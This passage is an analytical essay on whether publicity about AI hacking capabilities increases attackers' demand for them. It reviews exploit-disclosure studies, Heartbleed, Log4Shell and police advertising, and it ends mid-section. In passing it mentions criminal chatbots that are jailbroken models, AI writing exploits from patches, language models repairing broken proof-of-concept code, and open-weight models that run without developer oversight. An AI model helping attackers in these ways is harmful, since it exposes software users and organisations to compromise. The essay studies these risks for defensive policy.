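# Does Publicizing AI Offensive Capabilities Raise Attacker Demand for Them?

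## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI systems can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. AI companies announce what their new models can do, academics post papers on attack agents, security firms write up criminal tools, and newspapers cover all of it. Some people in the field see this publicity mainly as a warning that gives defenders time to prepare. Others worry that it also leads criminals and hostile states to want capabilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

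The two views are compatible, since attackers and defenders read the same news. In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. Such a warning is useful only if it reaches a wide audience. Researchers face a similar problem. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that avoiding offensive research may leave defenders unprepared for adversaries who explore it on their own, but grants that the research raises concerns about misuse and leakage. The dispute intensified in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos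 and Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. The two camps disagree mostly about the size of the advertising effect, which nobody can determine from the announcements themselves.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Researchers who find a vulnerability often write a proof of concept (PoC) to show that it is real. PoCs range from an input that only crashes the program to a working attack. Exploitation in the wild is the use of an exploit against real targets. A patch is the software maker's fix, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone first exploits or sells it.

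People who find a software flaw usually tell its maker first. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, that under coordinated disclosure the finder gives the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a patch before the details become public. Large organisations can then take over half a year to install a patch on 90% of their computers. News about a flaw therefore often arrives while many systems are still open to attack.

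Developers train most AI models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a way of getting an answer anyway. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run the model without the developer's supervision.

Here, publicity means public statements, demonstrations and press coverage that tell people a capability exists and how strong it is. Releasing the capability is a separate act, even if it happens at the same time. Framing is how the publicity describes the capability, for example as unprecedented and dangerous or as unreliable and easy to trace. Attacker demand is the money, time and effort that criminals or states are willing to spend to obtain a capability, and uptake is its actual use in attacks. The claim is that publicity raises demand above the level that availability alone would have produced. Whether the extra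 demand leads to uptake is a separate question.

### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the standard vocabulary for this worry. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards by what passes from one person to another.

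In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific data, such as a blueprint or, in computing, the source code for an attack tool. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of research prototypes of AI attack agents, found that the makers of at least 21 prototypes, or 39% of those it covered, had put the source code online, where any malicious actor could take it.

An idea hazard doesn't require such detail, because a general idea can be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. For example, developers have shown that an AI model can analyze a published patch and, within hours, write an exploit for the flaw the patch fixes, and a skilled attacker who hears only that knows what to attempt.

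An attention hazard can exist even when the ideas and data are already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so singling out the potent ones shortens an adversary's search. The usual historical example is an al-Qaeda memo crediting the group's enemies with drawing its attention to biological weapons. In computing, the nearest case is the criminal chatbot. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied posts on underground forums and found many requests for free access to such chatbots, which the press and security companies had covered heavily. The coverage had drawn attention to something that was already available. The apparent developers of one much-reported product conceded that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions, and that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak.

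Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. By that logic, announcing that a model is too dangerous to release could itself increase demand. He also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation activates states of mind that a dry account of the same facts would not. This is close to what framing means here.

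Bostrom's typology is limited as evidence because he explicitly declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. It also covers only true information, although an exaggerated claim about AI could prompt criminals to seek it out just as an accurate one could.

### What a reader learns from different kinds of publication

An attacker who reads a headline learns that a capability exists and that somebody finds it impressive, which can be enough to start a search. The headline leaves out which tasks the system does reliably, at what cost, and whether an outsider can get anything similar.

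A benchmark score is hard to translate into attacks, although it looks more precise. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high score on a test built from public vulnerabilities may partly reflect a model's prior exposure to published advisories, exploits and fixes. Each of the three AI systems tested successfully attacked between 161 and 201 of 209 disclosed vulnerabilities. In five software environments that the researchers had kept private, average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 1. The two collections differed in tasks, systems and scoring, so the gap does not measure how much exposure helps, but it does show how much the results depend on the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that one AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level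 hacking competition in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one.

A working tool gives attackers much more, because they can skip the design work and run it. An attack agent still needs a model, though, and the company that hosts the model can refuse requests or close accounts. An open-weight model removes that obstacle. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that people can use and modify released weights with no authority overseeing them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button". At this end of the range, "publicity" is an inadequate word because the attacker has received the capability itself.

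### From awareness to attack

Publicity can lead to an attack only through several steps. An attacker first learns of the capability and may then talk about it in forum threads, questions and requests. Some of those who talk about it will buy or try it, and some of them will go on to attack a real target.

An increase at one step may not lead to an increase at the next. Suppose 1,000 people hear of a tool, 100 discuss it, 10 try it and 1 attacks with it, and press coverage then doubles the audience. Attacks would double only if the second thousand resembled the first in skill and motive, and people drawn by a headline may well be less skilled than those who were already looking. If the newcomers discuss and try the tool at the same rate as the first thousand but none goes on to attack, discussion and trials double while attacks stay at 1.

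The forums show roughly this pattern. Hughes and colleagues found requests for access to criminal chatbots and long speculative threads about them, but no significant evidence of users describing success with them. Novices still needed the skill to spot and repair faulty code, and ready-made attack scripts already did much of what they wanted. The researchers caution that the most effective users may have little reason to post their results, so the lack of success reports is weaker evidence than it seems. State hackers need not discuss their work on criminal forums, so attacks could also rise without any visible rise in talk.

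Public vulnerability records show a similar break at a later step, where far more flaws became public but attackers did not get noticeably faster at using them. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among flaws that attackers were using within 90 days of publication, the median delay before the US government listed them as exploited stayed at two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. This delay measures speed and is weak evidence of how many attacks took place. The researchers leave open whether attackers were not yet using AI at scale or were using it in ways that the catalogues miss.

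### The comparison that would answer the question

Publicity has an effect on attacks if there are more of them than there would have been with the same capability and no publicity. Written out:

effect of publicity = attacks with the capability and publicity − attacks with the same capability and no publicity

The main difficulty is keeping the capability the same while varying only the publicity. Marginal risk, a related notion, compares a world in which a developer releases a model with one in which the developer does not, so the capability on offer differs between the two.

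The difference can be negative, because publicity also reaches defenders, who may install patches sooner. Attempts could rise while successful attacks fall, so a study has to state which it counts. It also has to specify the period it covers. If criminals would have discovered a tool on their own six months later, publicity may cause many extra attacks during those six months and none afterward.

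Nobody observes the world without publicity, so researchers have to approximate it with a comparison group. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Call the publicised group P and the comparison group C, and mark the periods before and after the news with 0 and 1. The estimate is

(P1 − P0) − (C1 − C0)

Suppose two equally strong attack tools become downloadable on the same day. One targets file servers, the other targets mail servers, and the press covers only the file-server tool. All the figures below are invented.

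| Attacks per month (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File servers, tool in the news | P0 = 40 | P1 = 100 | +60 |
| Mail servers, tool not in the news | C0 = 30 | C1 = 70 | +40 |

The estimated effect of publicity is (100 − 40) − (70 − 30) = 20 attacks a month. Attacks on file servers rose by 60, but attacks on mail servers rose by 40, which suggests that 40 of the 60 would have come anyway because of the tool's availability and other factors. A simple before-and-after comparison for file servers would have given an estimate of 60.

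This estimate assumes that, without the news, attacks on both groups would have grown by the same amount, and small changes to that assumption can change the result considerably. If attacks would instead have grown by the same proportion, file servers would have reached about 93 attacks, and the estimated effect shrinks to about 7.

Attackers may also move between the groups. If 5 of the monthly attacks on file servers came from people who would otherwise have attacked mail servers, then without the news mail servers would have seen 75 attacks, an increase of 45, and file servers 85. Publicity would have added 15 attacks on file servers and removed 5 on mail servers, a net gain of 10, but the formula would still return 20.

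### Two ways to be misled

The more serious of the two main confounds is that a new capability often becomes available at the same time as it is publicized. Companies tend to announce a model on the day customers can start using it. In the invented server example, if no mail-server tool had existed and attacks on mail servers had therefore risen only from 30 to 35, the formula would give 55, which combines the effect of having a tool with the effect of hearing about it. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that compared reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams before and after the release of ChatGPT and found an increase. The release both gave the public a new capability and publicized it, so we can't tell from the increase which of the two mattered.

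Withholding a model separates the announcement of a capability from its public availability only temporarily. Lbath and colleagues report that open-weight models tend to match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. A study that follows attacks for a year after an announcement will therefore probably also capture the effects of the release of a downloadable equivalent.

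The other confound is that observers look harder for attacks after the news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recorded increases in attacks could reflect AI assistance but could also result from better detection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 attacks happen every month and that analysts notice 20% of them before an announcement and 30% after it. Recorded attacks rise from 40 to 60 a month even though the actual number stays the same. A comparison group removes this error only if analysts increase their attention to both groups equally, which is unlikely when the headlines concern only one of them. Commercial motives also push the count up because, as Hughes and colleagues observe, security firms have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. Counts from network sensors that ran unchanged throughout are less exposed to the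 problem than counts of incidents that an analyst labeled as AI-assisted.

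## Whether publishing exploit code leads to more attacks

The effects of publishing exploit code are easier to study than the effects of headlines because each catalogued flaw has an identifying number, most public exploits have a date, and sensors across the internet record attempts to use particular flaws. Economists and security companies have used these records since the early 2000s to study whether publishing information about a flaw, with or without working code, leads to more attacks on it.

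### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, started from a simple model of what attackers gain and pay. An attacker pays once to write or obtain an exploit and then a small amount for every attack, and unpatched machines make the attacks more profitable. The expected number of attacks on a flaw is

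attacks = N × m × κ × F(G), with G = κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c)

N is the number of potential attackers, m is the share who know about the flaw, and κ is the number of attacks each can launch. G is an attacker's gain before paying for the exploit. It depends on the share of machines that have the flaw (n), the share whose owners have patched it (θ), the value of one success (ρ), and the cost of one attempt (c). F(G) is the share of attackers who can get an exploit for less than G.

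News about a flaw raises m. Working code also raises F, because people who could not have written an exploit can download one. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 potential attackers, 10% know about a flaw, 2% of those can get an exploit cheaply enough, and each of these launches 5 attacks, for a total of 100. Doubling awareness raises the total to 200, while code that raises the 2% to 20% raises it to 1,000. In practice, both kinds of publication also prompt owners to patch, which lowers G. Arora and his co-authors concluded that theory alone could not settle the net effect.

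The researchers therefore used 14 honeypots, computers set up only to record attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks can be counted without relying on victims to notice and report them. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random and searched the honeypots' traffic for attempts to exploit them, in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period a flaw was either secret, public without a patch, or public with one, and the secret flaws served as the control group.

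The paper subtracted the change in attacks on secret flaws from the change in attacks on public, unpatched ones, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks a day. This estimate is not very reliable. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the paper's calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect is about 0.25. That result depends on the earliest comparison, in which attacks on secret flaws dropped from 2.38 to 0.11 a day; without it, the average is slightly below zero. A regression that gave each flaw its own baseline put the effect at 0.11 attacks per machine per day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks.

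The same study included a variable for whether exploit code, or an explanation of how to exploit the flaw, was available. It had no significant effect, but the model already contained a separate term for nearly every attacked flaw, which left the variable almost nothing to explain. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws with one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from the patch how to build an exploit. If so, information can speed up attackers even when it doesn't include exploit code.

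Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that the finder immediately made public with flaws that the finder first reported privately. After immediate public disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they attribute the earlier end to faster countermeasures and warn against concluding that private reporting is better. A study that stopped soon after disclosure could therefore have recorded a rise in attacks that later disappeared.

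Data on zero-day attacks show a much larger jump. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarizes their 2012 study of 11 million Windows computers running software from the security company Symantec. They searched old download records for the first appearance of malicious files that antivirus software could by then detect. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of malicious file variants using these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, an increase of up to five orders of magnitude.

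Each variant in that count is a distinct file, and criminals often repackage one exploit many times to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase and think criminals were reusing proven exploits in other malware. Attacks also started from a very low level, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how far the attacks would have spread if the flaws had stayed secret. But its results make it hard to believe that disclosure has no effect on how many criminals use a flaw.

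### The Kenna and Cyentia reports

None of these studies separates the effect of exploit code from that of other information about a flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute tried to do so in two reports. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first, and Cyentia, a research firm, analyzed Kenna's data.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) follows 473 flaws until mid-2020. These were all the flaws, out of more than 18,000 added to the public catalogue in 2019, for which six data sources showed evidence of attacks. The Cyentia Institute reports that when exploit code was public before the software maker had a patch, exploitation started an average of 47 days earlier than when the patch came first. Attacks on the flaws with early exploit code also spread faster than organizations could patch for 12 of the 15 months studied, compared with about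 9 months for the whole sample.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) repeats the comparison with almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020, though only a small fraction of them had recorded attacks. The average shift is 98 days, which is the better-known figure, and the median is 90.

The figure rose from 47 in the first report to 98 in the second because the second followed attacks for longer, not because attackers had become twice as fast. Kenna Security measured how far one curve of cumulative attacks lies ahead of another, and that gap widens over time. The first report covered about 15 months and the second covered two years, so the second includes more of the period when the gap is wide. A still longer study would probably give a larger number. Kenna itself advises readers not to make much of the difference, and neither figure can be applied as a constant to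 the next exploit release.

The 98-day figure compares attacks on flaws where exploit code came before the patch with attacks on flaws where the patch came first. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* incorrectly described it as a lead over defenders.

A separate comparison covers all flaws with recorded attacks, whether or not exploit code came out before the patch. About a third of them had public exploit code. Sensors recorded nearly 15 times as much attack activity against those flaws as against the rest, and six times as many organizations reported it. Some flaws need no code, since an attacker can exploit them by typing the right text into a web form. To account for this, Kenna repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, and the ratio of attack activity rose to nearly 30.

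The second report also tested whether publishing code early helps defenders by making them patch sooner. Organizations instead took longer to fix flaws in the code-first group, averaging 63 days in the first year, compared with 53 days in the patch-first group. From this and a test of detection times, Kenna concluded that publishing code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders.

The report is not entirely clear about how the analysts grouped the flaws. The chart labels sort them by when exploit code appeared, but several captions describe flaws "exploited before" the patch. If the analysts had sorted by the date of the first attack, one group would have earlier attacks by definition. The labels and most of the text suggest that they used the date the exploit code appeared.

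### Most public exploits have no recorded attacks

Public exploit code and recorded attacks are both rare, which affects how to interpret a ratio of 15. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) searched two common repositories for exploits of 75,807 catalogued flaws. Over six years they found public exploits for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, but a minority of very late exploits raised the mean to 91 days.

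Kenna, which used more sources, found exploit code for 65 of every 1,000 flaws (6.5%) and recorded attacks on 37 (3.7%). Only 13 (1.3%) had both exploit code and recorded attacks.

| Per 1,000 flaws, 2017–2020 | Attacks recorded | No attacks recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No public code found | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

Of the flaws with public exploit code, 20% had recorded attacks, compared with under 3% of the rest, a ratio of about eight. Kenna Security had earlier reported a ratio of seven for flaws going back to 1999, so the association is not limited to one period. But most flaws with public code had no recorded attacks, so a code release does not reliably predict an attack. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), a paper on predicting which flaws will get working exploits, cites earlier research by Allodi and Massacci,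 who concluded that an entry in the public archive Exploit-DB is not a good indicator of real attacks.

The table also shows that nearly two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code. However, roughly nine-tenths of the recorded activity targeted flaws with public code. This is true whether Kenna's factor of 15 compares totals or averages per flaw, which the wording leaves unclear.

These shares depend on where researchers look for code. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected reports from 13 platforms and found at least one PoC for 21% of catalogued flaws, about five times the share that Householder's team found in two repositories. A wider search presumably also picks up more PoCs of little use to attackers.

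### Do the same flaws attract both researchers and attackers?

Exploit writers and attackers favor many of the same flaws. A serious flaw in a popular product earns a researcher attention and gives a criminal many targets, so it would draw attacks even if no code were public. Householder and colleagues found that more severe flaws and flaws of more common types were slightly more likely to get public exploits, and that some categories were much more likely to. The 15-fold difference therefore reflects both the effect of public code and the appeal of the flaws themselves. Restricting the comparison to flaws that allow remote control removes one difference between the groups, but the affected products still vary in how widely people use them and how easily attackers can reach them over the internet.

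The 98-day comparison has its own selection problem. *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, from Help Net Security, explains that researchers sometimes publish code before there is a patch because the software maker has ignored them. A maker that ignores researchers may also be slow to produce patches that customers can easily install. Its flaws would then stay open longer and attract more attackers with or without the code, and the slow patching would also explain the difference between 63 and 53 days. Kenna states that it ruled out all other explanations for the shift, but none of the three hypotheses it tested was that the flaws in the two groups were different to begin with.

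A difference-in-differences comparison with similar flaws that have no public code would remove any lasting difference in how attractive the flaws are to attackers, but it fails when researchers publish *because* attacks have begun. Fixed disclosure deadlines, such as a 90-day rule, could help because the release date then depends on when the researcher reported the flaw rather than on current attacks. A jump in attacks right after the deadline would therefore be good evidence that the release caused it.

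*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with firms that did not. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to a few large US firms for defensive work, and the number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not obtain it. If attackers had exploited the same share of disclosed flaws as before, the number of exploited flaws should also have risen, but it didn't change. Attackers may already have more public flaws than they can use, or many of the additional flaws may not have been worth attacking. The result is some evidence against the claim that disclosing more flaws leads to more attacks. It doesn't settle whether publishing exploit code does, because most disclosures come without code, and the study could follow them for only a few months.

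### Does published code make attacks easier to see?

Defenders use published exploits to write detection rules, often called signatures, that let a sensor recognize an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), which describes a tool for turning PoCs into such rules automatically, examined 45 flaws. For 33 of them, a Python PoC was public before the first published rule, by a median of 22 days. Analysts who have exploit code know what to look for, but they may miss attacks on flaws without public code. That would exaggerate the difference in attack rates between flaws with and without public exploits.

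Kenna considered whether attacks had been going on unseen until sensors received a signature for them. If so, it reasoned, detections would pile up as soon as the signature arrived. For 17% of flaws, the first detection anywhere did come on the day sensors received the signature. But less than 0.2% of all detections fell on that day, and Kenna concluded that better detection explains very little.

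The 0.2% can't support that conclusion. If attacks on a flaw ran at an even rate before and after the signature appeared, and sensors then recorded them for two years, the first day would contain one detection in 730, or 0.14%. A share below 0.2% is therefore about what we would expect if attackers had been active all along. The 17% is more informative, and it suggests that for a fair number of flaws, the recorded start of attacks is the date when anyone could first detect them.

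The timing of the signatures gives Kenna a stronger argument. Signatures came later when exploit code preceded the patch, perhaps because an uncoordinated release leaves security companies unprepared. Late signatures should delay the first recorded attacks, but recorded attacks in that group came earlier, so detection is unlikely to explain the 98 days. Detection is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 15-fold difference, because that figure compares flaws that have public code with flaws that don't, and Kenna did not report signature dates for that comparison.

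Researchers can avoid much of the problem by storing raw traffic, such as everything a honeypot receives, and searching it again once a signature exists. Bilge and Dumitras did something close to this when they searched old download records for known malicious files.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that its first measurement was wrong because a data collector had stored Exploit-DB entries as sightings of attacks, although each entry only records that someone published code. These entries made up 40% of the supposed evidence of exploitation. After the correction, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86. Anyone using the original data to test whether published code leads to attacks would have found a very strong correlation, because many of the same records counted as both published code and attacks.

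### Exploits that attackers already have

Publishing an exploit gives nothing new to an attacker who already has one. Attackers can use an exploit secretly for a long time, as in the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras found. Criminals also trade exploits privately, and *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) links this trade to later attacks.

Attack activity can start rising before a flaw is public. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* analyzed 103 days of data from the company's internet sensors and identified 68 surges in activity against particular vendors' products. The surges preceded the disclosure of 33 flaws from the same vendors, by a median of 11 days. A surge does not prove that the senders had an exploit for the flaw disclosed later, because they may have been mapping targets or trying older attacks. Still, a simple before-and-after comparison can wrongly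 attribute to publication an increase that had already begun.

Two kinds of data would help separate new attackers from old ones. Daily attack counts from well before the release would show whether attacks were already rising. If sensors store the full content of each attack, analysts can also compare it with the public code. Attackers who copied the code will usually send something similar, while those with private exploits may send something quite different. If copies made up most of a rise, that would be strong evidence that the release mattered, at least for the people who copied the code. Without the release, they might have attacked another flaw that week, so analysts would also have to check whether attacks on other flaws fell.

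None of the studies combines these designs. Taken together, they suggest that public code probably makes attacks on a flaw start earlier and reach more organizations. The effect is probably smaller than the raw ratios suggest, and nobody has measured it well. There is much less evidence that public code increases the total number of attacks across all flaws.

### Broken, booby-trapped and very fast

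Public code also varies widely in quality, and most counts of it don't separate crash demonstrations from working attacks. To test how often PoCs work, Dang and colleagues asked eight people with security expertise to reproduce 150 flaws from the published reports. The testers could reproduce only 42 (28%) directly. The reports typically lacked about 30% of the components a user needs, such as the exact software version or the steps that trigger the flaw. The success rate rose to 78.7% when the testers combined several sources and had a large language model fill in missing details and diagnose errors. An unskilled attacker would therefore often have to fix a public PoC before using it. In Arora's model, a release raises F by less than it would if the code worked as published, and a good AI assistant makes up part of the difference.

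Some published exploit code attacks the person who runs it. *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) examined 47,285 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered proof-of-concept exploits for flaws from 2017 to 2021. It found signs of malicious intent in 899 of them, or 1.9%. A typical example steals data from the user's computer or installs malware on it. The method relied on known malicious internet addresses, suspicious programs and hidden commands, so it would have missed well-disguised malicious code. It also didn't count fake exploits that do nothing. GitHub doesn't vet exploits, and a repository's popularity didn't indicate whether it was safe.

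Capable attackers can nevertheless turn a good PoC into an attack very quickly. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues cite an early report of an average of one hour and seven minutes between publication and weaponization, and a more recent case of exploitation within 22 minutes of disclosure. They call this a dramatic reduction, but comparing an average with a single fast case can't establish a trend. Other attacks took longer. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes a case in which honeypots recorded attacks on a network security product within six days of the code's release.

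Medians are even harder to compare, because each depends on which flaws and records the researchers include. Householder's team found that exploits appeared a median of two days after a flaw's publication. For serious flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* gives a median of 12 days. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* gives 610 days for the first PoC and 298 days for the first evidence of exploitation, but its open records miss any exploits published earlier elsewhere. The 22-minute case is a reasonable guide to how quickly a prepared attacker can use working code, but it is a poor forecast for a typical PoC, which may be incomplete. By Kenna's count, four out of five PoCs concern flaws with no recorded attacks.

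### What carries over to AI demonstrations without code

When an AI company shows that its model can write exploits but releases neither the model nor the exploits, more people learn that this is possible. In Arora's model, that resembles a rise in m. Exploits remain as hard to get for everyone without access, so F hardly changes. Kenna's figures of 98 days and 15 times come from releases that made exploits easier to get, so they are the wrong numbers for predicting the effect of an AI announcement.

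Results on information released without code are closer to the AI case. The shorter delay before the first attack on patched flaws, 16 days instead of 40, suggests that skilled attackers can do a lot with a technical description. Mitra and Ransbotham found that wider disclosure brings earlier attacks but about the same total. If that held for AI, publicity would mostly change when attackers act. Both studies concern particular flaws in particular products, though, so an attacker who reads about one knows what to target. An AI demonstration usually describes a method, and readers must still find a comparable model, get it to comply and choose a target, so fewer of them are likely to attack any one flaw. But the method may apply to thousands of flaws, and the exploit studies don't show which difference matters more.

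Many AI demonstrations fall between these cases. If a company publishes technical details of the flaws its model found, attackers receive ordinary vulnerability disclosures, and the older research applies directly to those flaws. If the company also publishes working exploits, the research on exploit code applies too.

The PoC repair experiment suggests that a model able to fix broken exploits makes years of old public code more useful to anyone who can run it. Attacks using old PoCs could therefore increase after a model's release even if its developer had announced nothing. Researchers who dated the increase from the press coverage would wrongly attribute it to publicity.

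Public awareness of a flaw may lead to more attacks even when exploiting it becomes no cheaper or easier. Stewart and Cross (2013) reviewed cases in which the public learned that attackers were already using a flaw, and argue that the news itself can attract more attackers.

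## Publicity without a tool: named flaws, advertisements and press coverage

Testing that argument requires cases where many more people heard about a means of attack but the means itself stayed the same. Software flaws rarely fit, because news of a flaw usually comes with technical detail. Illegal online services fit better, because a news story can publicize a drug market or an attack service without changing how it works.

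### What Twitter discussion predicts

*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras, 2015) examined whether Twitter posts reveal which flaws attackers are using. It matched tweets posted between February 2014 and January 2015 that mentioned a flaw's catalogue number to 5,865 flaws disclosed in that period. Its evidence of real attacks was Symantec's detection signatures, which covered 77 of the flaws, or 1.3%.

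The median flaw got 14 tweets, while 24 flaws got more than 1,000 each. Attackers exploited 11 of those 24, compared with about 1% of the rest. But close to half of all the exploited flaws had fewer than 50 tweets, so heavy discussion was not necessary for an attack.

The researchers then trained a program to flag exploited flaws using the tweets, the accounts that posted them and database entries such as severity scores. At the setting they chose, 45% of the flaws it flagged were in the Symantec record, and it flagged those a median of two days before Symantec's first signature or detection. With severity scores alone, that share never reached 9%.

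That is useful to someone deciding what to patch first, but it doesn't show that tweets lead to attacks. As with public exploit code, the same flaws may attract both tweets and attackers. Attacks also lead to tweets. The word "patch" was a good indicator of real attacks, and Sabottke and his co-authors explain that people often tweet about a flaw to warn others once exploits have appeared in the wild. Some of the most informative accounts belonged to computer repairers posting about viruses they had found in their shops. For Futex, a Linux flaw, the most influential tweets coincided with eight events in the flaw's history, the second of which was the appearance of a working exploit and the first attempts to use it.

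The two-day lead has a similar weakness. The researchers counted back from the date when Symantec recognized an exploit, and attacks may have begun before then.

A better test would use differences in attention unrelated to the flaw itself. For example, software makers disclosed 254 flaws on October 14, 2014, so each probably received less attention than it would have on a quieter day. If flaws disclosed on such days drew fewer attacks than equally severe flaws disclosed on quiet days, attention would be a plausible reason. The comparison could still miss a real effect, because administrators with hundreds of patches to install fall behind, which helps attackers.

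### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed was the most discussed flaw in the Twitter data, with more than 25,000 tweets. It affected OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use, and let attackers read private data from a server's memory. It was also unusually well marketed for a software flaw. Codenomicon, one of the two groups that discovered it, bought the domain heartbleed.com two days before disclosure.

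In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) searched recorded traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before its disclosure on April 7, 2014. SecurityWeek reported that the first attempt came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure, from a computer at the University of Latvia. BetaNews' *Heartbleed bug not exploited before disclosure* (2014) reports a total of 5,948 attempts from 692 machines.

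Since the researchers searched complete recordings, the jump can't come from analysts looking harder after the news. However, they had no recordings for most of the two years after March 2012, when the vulnerable version of OpenSSL entered circulation. The digital-rights group EFF examined two reports of earlier attacks and concluded that one was possibly a false alarm set off by a scanning tool, but found the other "much more troubling". The count of 692 machines after disclosure is also uncertain. Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014) notes that the scanners' intent was hard to discern and that some could have been researchers.

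Even if every attempt was hostile, the flaw's fame might have prompted few of them. Durumeric and colleagues describe the bug as simple to understand and exploit, so the announcement gave a competent programmer most of what an attack required. Exploit-DB had exploit code by April 8, the day of the first recorded attempt. In the terms of Arora's model, awareness (m) and access to exploits (F) rose at almost the same time, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

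A few attackers exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Log4j software library, before it was widely known. The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) reports that the two companies traced the first attacks to December 1 and 2, 2021, about a week before exploit code became public. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince said he saw no evidence of mass exploitation until after the disclosure. Burton, Kim and colleagues, who studied records of internet name lookups, date the start of broad attacks to December 9, shortly after the disclosure, led by cryptocurrency-mining malware. The flaw was therefore usable for at least a week before broad attacks began, but the later attackers received the news and the code together, so this case has the same problem as Heartbleed.

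Researchers and security staff also rushed to scan for Log4Shell. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) measured the scanning from the day of disclosure. It attributes the quick decline after the first rush especially to non-malicious scanners, which lost interest within days while malicious ones continued. Burton's team instead saw malicious scanning fall over time while companies kept testing their own defences into 2022. The teams used different records, which may explain the disagreement. A raw count of scans in the first week includes many by curious defenders.

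### Police advertisements against attack services

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many of the victims are people playing online games. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but many booter users believe it is harmless and effectively legal.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google search advertisements aimed at young people. People in the UK who searched for booter-related terms could see a warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The advertisements did not disrupt the booters themselves, so any effect had to come through demand.

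Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured that effect with honeypots that booters unknowingly used to relay their attacks. They compared attacks on UK targets with attacks on US targets because the two countries share a language and many online communities, but only people in the UK saw the advertisements. They set both series to 100 in June 2016 and fitted a straight line to each period.

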